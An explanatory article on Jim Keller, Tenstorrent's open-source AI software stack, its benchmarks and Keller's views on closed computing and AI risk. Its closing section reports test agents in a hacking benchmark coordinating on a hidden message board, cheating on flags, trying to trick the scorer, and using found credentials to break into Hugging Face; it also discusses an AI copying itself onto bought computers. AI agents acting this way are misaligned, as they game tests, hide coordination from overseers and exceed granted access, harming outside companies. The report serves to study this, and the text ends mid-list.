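# Jim Keller on open-source AI software and who controls AI development

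## Keller, Tenstorrent and the software it has opened

Jim Keller is a chip designer and the chief executive of Tenstorrent, a Toronto company that sells processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and publishes the software that runs them. Nvidia dominates the market for these processors, and programmers use its chips through CUDA, a proprietary platform. Keller argues that AI computing should be built on software and standards that anyone can use, and he has also discussed the risks of AI and who should control it. Tenstorrent's own releases are a natural first test of his argument about open computing because they show how much of an AI computer a company can make open and still sell the product.

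Keller helped design AMD's Zen processor architecture between 2012 and 2015 (Fortune, 2021). He also worked on processors at Apple, Tesla and Intel, according to *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute* (Wheatley, 2026). Ljubisa Bajic, Milos Trajkovic and Ivan Hamer founded Tenstorrent in 2016, with Keller as an early investor and adviser. Keller became its chief technology officer in January 2021 and replaced Bajic as chief executive in January 2023, according to Morgan's *Unleashing An Open Source Torrent On CPUs And AI Engines*. He still held the post in October 2026, when the company raised $1.5 billion.

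### The layers of an AI system and the kinds of openness

An AI application depends on a stack of layers, with the chip at the bottom. The next layer is low-level software, including kernels, which are small programs that run directly on an accelerator chip and do one operation or move data for it. A compiler translates a whole model into operations that the chip can carry out. Researchers write the model in a framework such as PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. The trained model comes next, and the application is at the top. A company can open one layer and keep the next one closed, so calling a product "open" means little without saying which layer is open.

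The word "open" also covers different legal arrangements. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under a public licence. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its developer has published the data and training code. Releasing weights raises safety objections that releasing a compiler does not. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement, such as Ethernet or RISC-V, a royalty-free standard for the instructions a processor executes. A licensed chip design, which the industry calls IP, is a processor design that customers pay to use or modify in their own chips.

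RISC-V causes the most confusion because the standard fixes what each instruction does but leaves the circuits to the designer, so a company can build a RISC-V processor and keep every detail of its design secret. Keller called RISC-V "an open source architecture" in the interview with Morgan, which blurs the difference between an open standard and an open-source design. Tenstorrent was more careful in *The Open Hardware Revolution* (2025), describing its software as open source, its hardware as built on open standards, and its chip designs only as "more transparent IP".

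### From promise to release

Tenstorrent originally planned to open its software in 2022. In June 2023 Keller admitted to EE Times Asia, in *Jim Keller on AI, RISC-V, Tenstorrent's Move to Edge IP* (2023), that "we weren't ready", and said the release was imminent. According to Morgan's interview, which The Next Platform published on 2 August 2023, the engineers had their first ten models working in 2022 and thought they could see how to reach thirty or fifty. Then they stalled and did what Keller called "two major rewrites" of the software. Keller said they were cleaning up the result and would open it before the end of the year.

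The code appeared at roughly that time, though the exact date is hard to establish. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code repositories, dates the repository of TT-Buda, Tenstorrent's compiler for whole models, to about November 2023. But a repository can exist for months before outsiders can see it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository for TT-Metalium, the low-level toolkit, was created in February 2023. A year later, on 2 February 2024, *Tenstorrent Engineers Talk Open-Sourced Bare-Metal Stack* (Ward-Foxton, 2024) reported that the company was opening its "bare-metal" software, which gives programmers access to the hardware at the lowest level. Tenstorrent had also just put hardware on sale for the first time, as evaluation kits for its Grayskull chip. The sale mattered as much as the licence, since a toolkit for one company's chips is of limited use to people who cannot buy them.

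By July 2025 Tenstorrent (2025) had marked TT-Buda as deprecated in its documentation. In February 2026 the company archived the repository, with a notice in *TT-Buda* directing readers to a new compiler, TT-Forge. Tenstorrent dated TT-Forge to the second quarter of 2025 in slides for a talk at Argonne National Laboratory. In November 2026 the company still described TT-Forge as a public beta.

The archive notice names TT-Buda's successor but doesn't explain the change. The closest Tenstorrent comes to giving a reason is its case for MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), the open-source compiler framework underneath TT-Forge. MLIR lets engineers describe a program at several levels of detail and translate it from one level to the next. In *TT-Forge™*, Tenstorrent argues that this modular design works across many frameworks and lets the compiler support new operations and hardware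 quickly. It also expects to benefit as other organisations extend MLIR. This suggests, but does not establish, that TT-Buda was harder to extend. The licence gave some protection to anyone who had built on TT-Buda, because they could keep and change their copy, but it did not oblige Tenstorrent to go on maintaining the code.

### How a model reaches the chip

A researcher can use a few lines of PyTorch to write a neural network layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a second set of numbers and replaces any negative results with zero. TT-Forge receives this code through a frontend called TT-XLA, which turns it into a graph of operations in StableHLO, a vocabulary that compilers for different chips can share. TT-XLA also accepts models from JAX, Google's framework, and can spread a model over several chips. A second frontend, TT-Forge-ONNX, handles other formats on a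 single chip.

The graph then goes to TT-MLIR, the backend. Tenstorrent's *TT-Forge Backend Compiler* describes TT-MLIR as lowering the graph into code specific to the company's hardware. The compiler does this by rewriting the graph in stages, each closer to the hardware. For common operations, the compiled code uses TT-NN, a library of ready-made neural network operations such as matrix multiplication. TT-NN runs on TT-Metalium, whose kernels carry out the operations on the chip.

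Programmers can work at any of these levels. Tenstorrent recommends TT-Forge for those who want an automatic route without writing kernels, TT-NN for those who prefer to assemble a model by hand in Python, and TT-Metalium for those who need full control or an operation that the library lacks. Because the source is available, an engineer who finds that the compiler produces slow code for one operation can go down a level, read the existing kernel and replace it. Tenstorrent advertises this access in *TT-Metalium™* with the words "No black boxes, encrypted APIs, or hidden functions."

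### A TT-Metalium program, step by step

A Tenstorrent card plugs into an ordinary computer, the host. The card has its own main memory and a processor made up of many Tensix cores. According to Tenstorrent's *Lab 1*, a teaching exercise, each core contains a small, fast local memory, an engine that does the heavy matrix and vector arithmetic, two routers that move data in and out, and five small RISC-V processors. Two of the five control the routers. Of the other three, one issues the engine's commands and two move data between local memory and the engine's registers.

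The hardware works on tiles, usually blocks of 32 × 32 numbers. In *Matmul (Single Core)* Tenstorrent gives a complete program that multiplies two matrices, A and B, on one core:

1. The host program rearranges A and B so that the numbers of each tile sit next to one another, and copies them into the card's main memory.
2. A reader kernel fetches one tile of A and one tile of B and places them in circular buffers, which are short queues in the core's local memory.
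3. A compute kernel waits until both tiles have arrived, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total in the engine. It then frees the space in the buffers. When a tile of the answer is complete, it puts that tile in an output buffer.
4. A writer kernel copies the finished tile from the output buffer to the card's main memory.
5. After the last tile, the host copies the whole answer back.

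Each buffer has room for two tiles, so the reader can fetch the next pair while the engine processes the current one. Without that overlap, the engine would sit idle during every fetch.

Two 64 × 64 matrices make a small example. Each splits into four tiles, two across and two down, and so does the answer, C. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices, applied to tiles instead of single numbers, the top-left tile of the answer is

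C₀₀ = A₀₀B₀₀ + A₀₁B₁₀

where the first subscript gives the tile's row and the second its column. Every other output tile is likewise the sum of two tile products, which makes eight tile multiplications in all. The kernels go through them in this order:

| Output tile | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| C₀₀ | A₀₀ × B₀₀ | A₀₁ × B₁₀ |
| C₀₁ | A₀₀ × B₀₁ | A₀₁ × B₁₁ |
| C₁₀ | A₁₀ × B₀₀ | A₁₁ × B₁₀ |
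| C₁₁ | A₁₀ × B₀₁ | A₁₁ × B₁₁ |

One tile multiplication takes 32³, or 32,768, multiplications of single numbers. Eight tile multiplications take 262,144, or 64³, the same number as in the textbook method. Tiling splits the work into pieces of the size the engine accepts but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic.

The table also shows a weakness in the simple program. Every input tile appears twice, so the reader fetches from main memory sixteen times to get eight different tiles. In Tenstorrent's example, which uses 640 × 640 matrices with twenty tiles to a side, the reader fetches each input tile twenty times. In Tenstorrent's *Lab 2*, students improve on this by dividing the output tiles among many cores and keeping partial results in local memory. Much of the work of making an AI chip fast is of this kind, and a public kernel lets outsiders see how the vendor's engineers did it.

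It also shows why it is hard to move programs from one company's chips to another's. *Lab 1* contrasts this arrangement with graphics processors, which rely on very large numbers of parallel threads. A TT-Metalium programmer instead writes separate kernels for moving data and for computing, and has to coordinate them. Software written around threads has to be redesigned to suit such a machine. Tenstorrent said at a 2026 event that its new kernel language, TT-Lang, can convert CUDA kernels in seconds with the help of AI. That claim covers only the conversion time, and a converted kernel may still run slowly.

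### What stays closed

Tenstorrent releases TT-Metalium and TT-NN under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the code, even inside a closed product. It applies the same licence to TT-MLIR, TT-XLA and the driver software that connects the host to the card. Some ready-to-install packages include third-party libraries, which keep their own terms.

Keller told Morgan in 2023 that Tenstorrent's chip contained too many "dirty bits", meaning proprietary parts, to publish as it stood. He wanted the engineers to prepare an abstract version, a clean RISC-V AI processor that students could download, simulate and alter, and he hoped to open-source that. He said Tenstorrent had already released the design of a vector unit, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once. The main processors remain commercial products, and Evertiq's *AI chip startup Tenstorrent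 raises $1.5 billion in Series E* (2026) lists, among the uses of the new money, the AI and general-purpose processor designs that the company licenses to customers building their own chips.

This makes some of the company's marketing too broad. In March 2026 Tenstorrent (2026) introduced a desktop workstation, the QuietBox 2, as having a "fully open source stack". The phrase is wrong if the stack includes the chip, as it ordinarily does in descriptions of AI systems. It is close to right for the layers between the chip and the model, with some doubt about firmware, the code that runs on the card and manages functions such as power and start-up. Tenstorrent has a public firmware repository, which makes it more open than a vendor that ships only binaries, but this does not establish that every program on the card has public source.

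Tenstorrent's most recent hardware release is for chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine in one package to make a larger one. In October 2025 Tenstorrent launched the Open Chiplet Atlas, with a draft specification meant to let chiplets from different companies work together. A year later it released a beta of the accompanying Harness, as Design & Reuse reported in *Tenstorrent Releases Open Source Beta of the Open Chiplet Atlas® (OCA) Harness*. The beta goes beyond a specification but isn't a full processor design. It provides hardware source code for a security processor that checks the chiplet's software at start-up, a controller for power, clocks and temperature, ports for debugging and testing, and the logic that carries data between chiplets. BOS Semiconductors, another chip company, contributed the original version of that logic, and lowRISC helped with the open-sourcing.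 Tenstorrent plans a full release for January 2027.

The Harness supplies the parts every chiplet needs, but not the features that make a particular chiplet worth buying. Wei-Han Lien, Tenstorrent's chief processor architect, said it would free design teams to "focus on their core IP". Tenstorrent's own core IP, the Tensix AI cores and the Ascalon general-purpose processors, is not part of the release.

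### Use and maturity

Developers' interest in the low-level software has grown from a small base. The repository that holds TT-Metalium and TT-NN had 820 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, in April 2025 and 1,378 in March 2026, while its forks, or personal copies, rose from 149 to 375. TT-Forge had only 189 stars in March 2026. Stars measure attention more than use, so the number of changes is better evidence of actual work. In figures from early 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 8,897 changes by 339 people over a year, which makes it a busy project. The count doesn't separate employees from volunteers, so it doesn't establish whether the project would survive if Tenstorrent lost interest.

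Tenstorrent also pays bounties to outside contributors who fix problems it has marked. In August 2026 its project directory listed 151 projects, some its own and some from the community, including a university teaching lab that runs kernels on a simulated chip. BOS Semiconductors covers TT-Forge in its developer kit. The kit's guide, *Compiler Based Implementation*, warns that a wrongly configured model can fail to compile, run slowly or give incorrect results, and leaves users to check compatibility.

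Tenstorrent also publishes speed targets beside its measurements, which allows a more direct check. The figures below, from Tenstorrent's page for its TT-NN package, are in tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user. All are for Wormhole, the chip generation before the current Blackhole.

| Model | System | Measured | Target | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Galaxy server | 72.5 | 80 | 91% |
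| Qwen 2.5 72B | QuietBox workstation | 15.4 | 20 | 77% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | QuietBox workstation | 24.9 | 33 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | n300 card | 22.1 | 30 | 74% |
| Whisper (speech recognition) | n150 card | 105.0 | 45 | 233% |

The four language models fell short of their targets, three of them by about a quarter, while the speech model ran at more than twice its target. Few AI chip vendors publish their own shortfalls, but these figures have limits. The language models were answering prompts of only 128 tokens, far shorter than the documents and code that people now give to such systems. In November 2026, the page for version 0.82.0 still listed a Mixtral figure from an October 2025 build and a Whisper figure from a December 2025 build. The measurements also come from demonstration programs in the TT-Metalium repository, so they are weak evidence of how well TT-Forge does with a model that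 nobody has tuned by hand.

At the 2026 event where it presented TT-Lang, Tenstorrent said that about 90% of the models it had tried from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, ran on its hardware, after thousands of attempts. It extrapolated this to roughly 2.5 million models. The larger number assumes that the untested models resemble the tested ones, and a model that runs may not run at a competitive speed. On 16 November 2026, Tenstorrent reported a speed of 5,300 tokens per second per user for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a newer, Blackhole version of its Galaxy server. Both the model and the chip differ from those in the table, so it is unclear from this result how much of the gain came from better software.

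## Keller's case against closed AI computing

Keller made his fullest argument for open AI computing in the 2023 interview with Morgan. Morgan began by asking why anyone needed another AI chip when so many startups had tried and struggled, and Keller replied, "Well, the world abhors monopoly." His argument was mostly about business. He said Nvidia's profits would attract rivals, and rivals who shared their work would catch up faster.

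### Margins and duplicated work

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the cost of making it. Keller said that a company with a margin much under 10% will struggle, while one above 50% will "invite competition". Companies that built their own products could avoid paying someone else a 60% or 80% margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $5,000 at 80%. A rival with the same costs could halve the $5,000 price and still keep a 60% margin.

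Keller admitted that a lower price is often not enough to win customers. Venture capitalists had described AI software startups that raised $50 million and paid Nvidia $40 million of it. Keller estimated that $10 million of Tenstorrent hardware would do the same job, but only after "a lot more work", and a company in a hurry would rather pay the higher price. The extra work is a form of lock-in, the difficulty of switching suppliers after writing software for one supplier's system. Keller expected buyers to look harder for alternatives once the excitement faded.

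Some have done so, partly because of the wait for Nvidia machines. In *Jim Keller*, a June 2026 interview in EE Times, Keller described customers with $100 million orders at Nvidia who faced a year's wait and took a $20 million Tenstorrent machine in the meantime "because it's a lot cheaper". The wait probably mattered as much as the price. The two sums do not show how much the customers saved, since Keller did not say that the smaller machine would do the same amount of work.

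Keller's case for open source rests on a different kind of waste, duplicated work. He told Morgan that twenty companies would each have 50 people spend two years building "exactly the same thing", and that open development would have moved much faster. Twenty such teams use 2,000 person-years, where one would use 100. The real saving would be smaller, because a shared project needs coordination and each company must still adapt the result to its own chip. Keller also described the startups as doing "fifty random different things that didn't work", which is hard to reconcile with twenty identical projects. Perhaps the chips differed while much of the software around them was the same. A shared project could then have saved only part of the work, since kernels depend heavily on the chip they run on.

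Keller hoped to open-source a simplified AI processor that open-source compilers could use as a common target. Such compilers already existed, and Keller praised one of them, TVM, which Tenstorrent used. But they had no "clean target underneath", meaning no common hardware design to translate programs for. Keller argued that if the startups had all worked on variations of one open design and contributed their improvements, they might together have produced a credible alternative to Nvidia.

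Keller found it odd that this had not happened, because AI had been "amazingly open with models and frameworks" while running on "very proprietary hardware". Morgan objected that many models and frameworks were not open at all. Meta's LLaMA came with commercial restrictions, and OpenAI had become more closed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Keller agreed that there had been "some very uneven terrain". His complaint about hardware still stands, but closed hardware looks less like an exception in an otherwise open field.

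It also bears on Keller's claim that open source is a one-way street: "When people went to Linux, nobody went back to Unix." Linux is a free operating system that replaced commercial versions of Unix on most servers. The example works for users, who had little reason to go back to paying, but OpenAI's change of course suggests that it works less well for producers. Tenstorrent has pointed out that Apple's macOS would not exist without BSD Unix, which is open source. A company can therefore also build a proprietary product from open code.

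### CUDA as a swamp

In February 2024 Keller criticized Nvidia's CUDA software in a series of posts on X, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Jim Keller criticizes Nvidia's CUDA, x86*. Investors often call CUDA Nvidia's moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out. Keller, who had spent years designing x86 chips, wrote that CUDA was "a swamp, not a moat", and that x86, the instruction set of most PC processors, "was a swamp too". He complained that Nvidia had built CUDA "by piling on one thing at a time", which had made it awkward to program.

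Keller went further in a follow-up post, writing, "Basically nobody writes CUDA." Keller added that those who did probably got slow programs, which was why tools such as Triton, TensorRT and Mojo existed. Keller more likely meant the open-source Triton language for writing kernels, since the post was about writing fast code, though Tom's Hardware took the name to mean Nvidia's Triton server software.

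Keller may be right that few people write CUDA directly, but many more depend on it. TensorRT, one of his examples, is Nvidia's own software for speeding up models on Nvidia's processors. A developer who uses it may never write a line of CUDA and still be unable to change supplier. The same is true of a researcher whose PyTorch program calls Nvidia's libraries in the background.

Tom's Hardware largely agreed with Keller that years of additions had made CUDA slower and harder to use, but noted that they had also made it complete and backward compatible, and that platforms of this kind are less fragmented than the alternatives. A company with ten years of working code has good reason to value those qualities over elegance, because its old programs keep running on new chips and the library it needs probably exists. Keller is criticizing the quality of CUDA's design, but a moat depends on how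 much customers would have to spend to leave, which can be a lot even when the platform is badly designed.

Nvidia has since changed how programmers can use CUDA, with an update called CUDA Tile. In the older style, the programmer decides how to divide the data and how to use the chip's memory and threads. With CUDA Tile, the programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers, called tiles, and Nvidia's compiler works out the details. According to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Might End the 'CUDA Moat' With Its Latest Update*, Keller believes this will make it easier to move programs to other companies' chips. Zuhair paraphrases Keller as reasoning that other tools, including Triton, already use tiles, and that higher-level code contains fewer details specific to one chip. Tenstorrent has an interest in this because its hardware also works on tiles.

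Zuhair draws the opposite conclusion because the new system translates programs into Tile IR, an intermediate language that Nvidia has tuned for its own hardware, and easier programming gives developers another reason to stay with Nvidia. The update could plausibly make leaving easier while also making developers less inclined to leave. Which effect matters more will depend on whether other companies' compilers can handle the same programs and make them run at a competitive speed. Keller's prediction covers only whether those compilers can handle the programs, not how fast the programs would run.

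### Tenstorrent's "An open future"

Tenstorrent's *An open future* (April 2025) turns this commercial argument into one about society. It has no named author, so its claims belong to Tenstorrent and not necessarily to Keller, although it reuses the swamp metaphor.

Tenstorrent starts from Bell's Law, named after the computer engineer Gordon Bell. In the company's version, each decade brings a new class of computer that many more people can use: mainframes in the 1950s, minicomputers in the 1960s, and eventually personal computers, the web and mobile phones. Each step raised performance tenfold and cut cost tenfold. Tenstorrent compares a fully equipped IBM PC, which cost $4,500 in 1981, with a $1,129 iPhone that is millions of times faster. The list gives the 1970s to supercomputers, which don't fit the pattern because they were far more expensive than the minicomputers before them and did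 little to widen access.

Tenstorrent says AI threatens to break the pattern because it needs so much silicon and energy that only a few companies can afford to build the largest systems. Those companies would then own "the means of intelligence production," and everyone else would pay whatever they asked. Tenstorrent sees an early sign of this in cloud computing and quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain on the "new gatekeepers" that the cloud created.

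Tenstorrent cites the PC market, which Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processors dominated, as a historical warning. It contrasts Microsoft's 50.2% margin in 1999 with the operating margins of PC makers. Compaq struggled to reach 5% in the late 1990s, and Dell, with a much better supply chain, typically managed about 10%. Windows had more than 90% of the market in 2001 and, by Tenstorrent's count, still has over 70%. In Tenstorrent's account, a market becomes a swamp when a dominant company stops innovating and protects itself with needless complexity, licence fees and bundled products.

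But Tenstorrent's first list also includes the PC as one of the machines that widened access. Hundreds of millions of people bought PCs while Microsoft and Intel controlled the main parts. The precedent therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Tenstorrent draws. Closed control let two companies take most of the profit and may have slowed innovation, but it did not keep computers from the public. AI could be cheap, widely used and controlled by a few suppliers and still fit Bell's Law quite well, so Tenstorrent's deeper objection is to the control.

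The proposed remedy is to open the whole stack, starting with the hardware and low-level software. Tenstorrent classes both of these layers and applications as closed today, and models as mixed. It predicts that opening the hardware and its software would set off "a domino effect upstream", and cites Ethernet and PCIe, the standard for plugging cards into a computer, as cases in which a shared specification led to mass adoption. Those cases show that open standards can spread and lower prices, but not that opening one layer leads companies to open the layers above it. An open compiler can run secret models as well as public ones, so it gives a developer who keeps a model closed for profit or safety no new reason to release it.

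Tenstorrent defines "open" as affordable, transparent and modifiable. Only the last two describe openness in the usual sense, since a fully documented machine can still cost millions. Including affordability makes the definition more attractive, but it also adds a claim about prices that anyone can check. The company also says that "the entire stack" must be open or the swamp will remain, but its own commercial processor designs do not meet that standard.

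### Whether AI is getting cheaper

Tenstorrent accepts that the cost of each arithmetic operation is falling, but claims that the cost per token of inference (running a trained model) is "still climbing". It gives three causes: larger models such as GPT-4.5, reasoning models that do more work before answering, and demanding new uses such as image generation. Keller had earlier forecast rapidly falling costs in a conversation with Jordan Peterson and Jonathan Pageau.

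All three causes involve a new service that does more than the old one. GPT-4.5 cost more to run than smaller models, but that doesn't show what an answer of last year's quality costs this year. Reasoning models mainly use more tokens per answer, which raises the answer's price even if the price per token stays the same. Tenstorrent also applies a different test to earlier computers. It counts the iPhone as progress because the phone offers vastly more computing for less money, but it judges AI by the price of the newest and most demanding systems.

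Total spending on AI can rise even as its price falls. If the price of a certain kind of answer falls from ten cents to one cent and people ask for fifty times as many, spending rises fivefold. The data-centre spending that Tenstorrent cites, which grows by tens of billions of dollars a year, measures the size of the industry, while the price of using AI may be falling. *An open future* contains no series of prices for a fixed task, which is the evidence its claim would need.

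Tenstorrent's own list prices are a small test of the same question. The company lists three generations of its QuietBox workstation at $15,000, $11,999 and $9,999. The last two are nearly the same machine for this purpose, each with four Blackhole chips, 480 Tensix cores and 128 GB of memory for the chips, so the price of a fixed amount of computing fell by about a sixth. The price of the larger Galaxy server may have risen. Tenstorrent (2026) announced it in April at a starting price of $110,000, while the product page, *Run Anything, Fast*, lists a server with the same 32 chips and the same memory at $160,000. The page is undated, so it is unclear which price came first. One vendor's list prices can't settle a question about the whole industry, but they show that hardware prices need not move in one direction.

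### What an affordable system can run

The March 2026 announcement of the QuietBox 2 is the best evidence for Tenstorrent's promise of affordable AI. Tenstorrent (2026) says the $9,999 machine plugs into an ordinary wall socket and runs models of up to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. "You can own your AI future," Keller said in the release. The machine is a real option for a small company that wants to keep its data in the building, though it costs more than twice as much as the 1981 PC that Tenstorrent cites, before adjusting for inflation.

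The largest open-weight models need much more hardware. Keller told EE Times that 16 Galaxy servers, with 512 chips in total, could run DeepSeek-671B, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at up to 350 tokens per second for each of 32 users. The table compares the two ends of the range. Its last row is the price of one server multiplied by 16, excluding cabling, installation and any discount.

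| System | AI chips | Memory for the chips | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuietBox (Wormhole) | 8 | 96 GB | $15,000 |
| QuietBox (Blackhole) | 4 | 128 GB | $11,999 |
| QuietBox 2 | 4 | 128 GB | $9,999 |
| Galaxy (Blackhole) | 32 | 1 TB | $110,000 or $160,000 |
| 16 Galaxy servers | 512 | 16 TB | $1.76 million or $2.56 million |

The DeepSeek system costs between 176 and 256 times as much as the workstation. Much of that money pays for speed. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 GB, which is over five times the memory on the QuietBox 2's chips but less than the memory of a single Galaxy server. One Galaxy could therefore hold the model, with some room for users' conversations, and run it more slowly. Keller made the same point to EE Times, saying that "relatively modest-sized hardware can run big models" and that customers add chips when they want very high speeds. Even so,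 a server costs $110,000 or more, which an institution could afford but most individuals could not.

The system is more economical when many users share it. At its launch event in May 2026, Tenstorrent said its hardware could serve DeepSeek at these speeds for $6 per million tokens. Thirty-two users at 350 tokens per second each produce 11,200 tokens a second, or about 968 million a day. At that price, a system in constant use would bring in about $5,800 a day, or $2.1 million a year. That would cover its purchase price in ten to fifteen months, before electricity, staff and other costs. No real service is busy all the time, so the actual period would be longer.

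An individual could afford the tokens from such a system, but someone else would own it. *An open future* warns against this arrangement, unless many competing providers run the machines. Cheaper hardware would help more providers enter the market. That is a more modest benefit than universal ownership, and it depends more on the hardware's price than on whether anyone can read its source code.

In 2023 Keller gave Morgan a target of AI training "5X to 10X cheaper" than on comparable graphics processors. The projected savings came mostly from engineering. Tenstorrent's design passes data directly between chips, so it needs less memory bandwidth, and it avoids the expensive stacked memory and the separate network switches that Nvidia sells. A company could do all of this with closed software, so the price of a Galaxy is not by itself evidence for open source, though openness may reduce costs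 further by letting others improve the code or offer a competing product.

### Who gains from openness

Openness also helps Tenstorrent compete for Nvidia's customers. Potential buyers have code that works on Nvidia's chips and worry about depending on a smaller supplier. Free, readable software makes Tenstorrent's hardware easier to try and gives buyers some protection if the company fails. When Tenstorrent raised money in December 2024, Keller said investors had realised that "the way to win is to get developers on board" by giving them the tools to own their technology, according to insideHPC's *Tenstorrent Closes $693M+ Series D Round* (2024).

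Tenstorrent makes money by selling hardware and licensing chip designs. Keller told Morgan that the company had once asked to license a processor from Arm, whose designs are in most mobile phones, but the license was too expensive and Arm did not want to modify the processor. Tenstorrent designed its own RISC-V processor instead and was surprised that other companies wanted to license it. By June 2026 Keller was offering these designs to the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm and to the largest cloud companies, and he told EE Times he was hoping for "a big deal" with one of them.

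Tenstorrent's commercial interest in openness does not make Keller's argument wrong. Nvidia's high margins raise its customers' costs no matter who complains about them, and Keller's experience with Arm is a fair example of what it means to depend on a supplier. The commercial interest does help explain why Tenstorrent gives away its software, which makes its chips easier to sell, but charges for its processor designs. Tenstorrent benefits from openness as a challenger, but it might see less benefit in it if it came to dominate the market.

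Tenstorrent now has the money to keep competing. In October 2026 it closed a $1.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $6.2 billion, more than double its 2024 value, according to *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026). Some of the money will go towards deploying Galaxy servers. Keller said in June that Tenstorrent was building 1,000 of them and had sold at least half. That is a respectable start, but still small compared with the sales of a company that takes single orders of $100 million.

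The funding followed months of reports that Tenstorrent might be sold. Dina cites a Bloomberg report from May 2026 of talks with companies including Intel and Qualcomm. In June, Shilov (2026), in *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims*, relayed a report of a possible $8 billion to $10 billion deal with Qualcomm. Later that month, Keller declined to discuss bids with EE Times but confirmed that Tenstorrent was aiming for a stock market listing and said its investors were "very hot on IPO". In July he publicly denied the Qualcomm report, according to TechNews' *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？* (2026). By October he was telling Bloomberg that the company had chosen to raise money instead of selling, which suggests a sale had been a real possibility, even if the reported Qualcomm deal was not.

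A new owner could not take back the software that Tenstorrent has already published under the Apache 2.0 licence, because the licence gives permanent rights to anyone who follows its terms. It also could not close RISC-V or Ethernet, which Tenstorrent does not own. But it could build the next version of the compiler on the existing public code, including work by outside contributors, and release it under a proprietary licence. It could also stop paying the engineers who maintain the open version, raise the price of the chips or refuse to license the designs to new customers. Existing licensees would have to rely on their contracts. If Tenstorrent listed on the stock market instead, its management would still make all these decisions, but under pressure from different shareholders. Developers who kept their own copy of the software would still need someone to make the chips it runs on.

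## Keller on AI risk and concentrated power

In his commercial argument, Keller does not address the possibility that AI itself could be dangerous. He discussed that most fully with the psychologist Jordan Peterson and the artist Jonathan Pageau in The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI: The Beast or Jerusalem?* (2022). The producer dates the episode to 23 November, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Keller had given shorter answers to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2020, while still at Intel. He does not seem to have discussed the subject at similar length since the Peterson episode, so his main statements about AI risk predate today's AI agents.

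Keller is optimistic about AI even though he expects it to become powerful. In the Peterson conversation he put the human brain at about 10¹⁸ operations a second and the largest AI computers at about 10¹⁶, though he warned that the comparison could be completely wrong. He expected that within ten years a single researcher could afford a computer as smart as a human. The model on it could then "go on Amazon and buy 100 more of those computers and copy itself". People who fear an AI takeover describe much the same scenario, and Keller disagrees with them mainly about the goals such a system would have.

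### Cats, ants and different interests

Pageau described a machine familiar from films, one that fights for survival and sees humans as an obstacle. Keller replied that very different minds pursue different things. He said people do not wake up wanting to "stomp out all the cats", and that cats, ants, birds and mathematicians mostly get on with their own lives. He recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live peacefully beside far more intelligent machines because their goals rarely overlap. He had made the same argument in the 2020 Fridman interview, saying he could not see why a superintelligence would want to "fight over some square foot of dirt".

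Peterson interpreted Keller as saying that people who fear AI assume resources are fixed. Keller does think the world is far from its limits. He described land and oceans as mostly empty and energy as plentiful, and imagined a trillion people and a trillion AIs spread over several planets.

Keller's list of creatures that mind their own business includes cats, which people are fond of, but it also includes ants and people who build houses. A builder who levels a plot will destroy the ants' nests without having anything against ants. Sailors who brought rats and pigs to Mauritius likewise helped exterminate the dodo without intending to. A powerful agent can do great harm if pursuing its goal uses up something that others depend on and it doesn't care enough to work around them. Long-run abundance does not prevent this, because the conflict is over what is available now. Some of Keller's customers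 faced a year's wait for Nvidia machines, and a model trying to get a hundred more computers would be competing with them.

The argument also depends on an AI's interests being very unlike ours, and Keller gave Fridman a reason to doubt that. Asked whether a superintelligence would inherit the darker side of human nature, he said that people live in tension between good and bad forces and that he didn't know why AI would be different. He described a competitive world "where your good is somebody else's evil". He said the malignant part of it seemed to limit itself, "although occasionally it's super horrible". An AI that shared that much of human nature might not keep to its own niche.

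### People and weapons

Keller told Peterson that he worries "a lot more about people burning down the world" than about AI. He said that people who gain unchecked power "typically run amok". Pageau, who sees AI as an extension of human power, thought it inevitable that someone would turn it into a weapon. Keller answered that existing weapons could already destroy far more than the planet, and that a gun able to hit everyone in a room without aiming does not need much intelligence. He doubted that adding intelligence would be the tipping point.

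But the danger of a weapon also depends on how many people can use it, how fast they can act and whether anyone can trace the attack. Keller credits mutual deterrence with getting the world through the nuclear age. Deterrence works only if others can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose, and an AI system copying itself across rented computers might meet neither condition. Keller also said that weapons could become much more effective without very smart AI. If so, the danger from AI weapons will come well before superintelligence.

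Keller's ranking of people above AI as a danger is also hard to apply once people are using AI. If people are the main danger, it matters a great deal what tools they have and who has them. That supports his distrust of concentrated power, but it is also a reason to worry about misuse of open-weight models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model library Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

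The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI kept them in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises what happened:

1. On 8 July an agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. It used an internal software cache to set up a message board, and more than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours.
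2. Within four hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task.
3. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. They therefore looked for ways to trick it or tamper with it.
4. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server share unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using this method to take data and seek deeper access.

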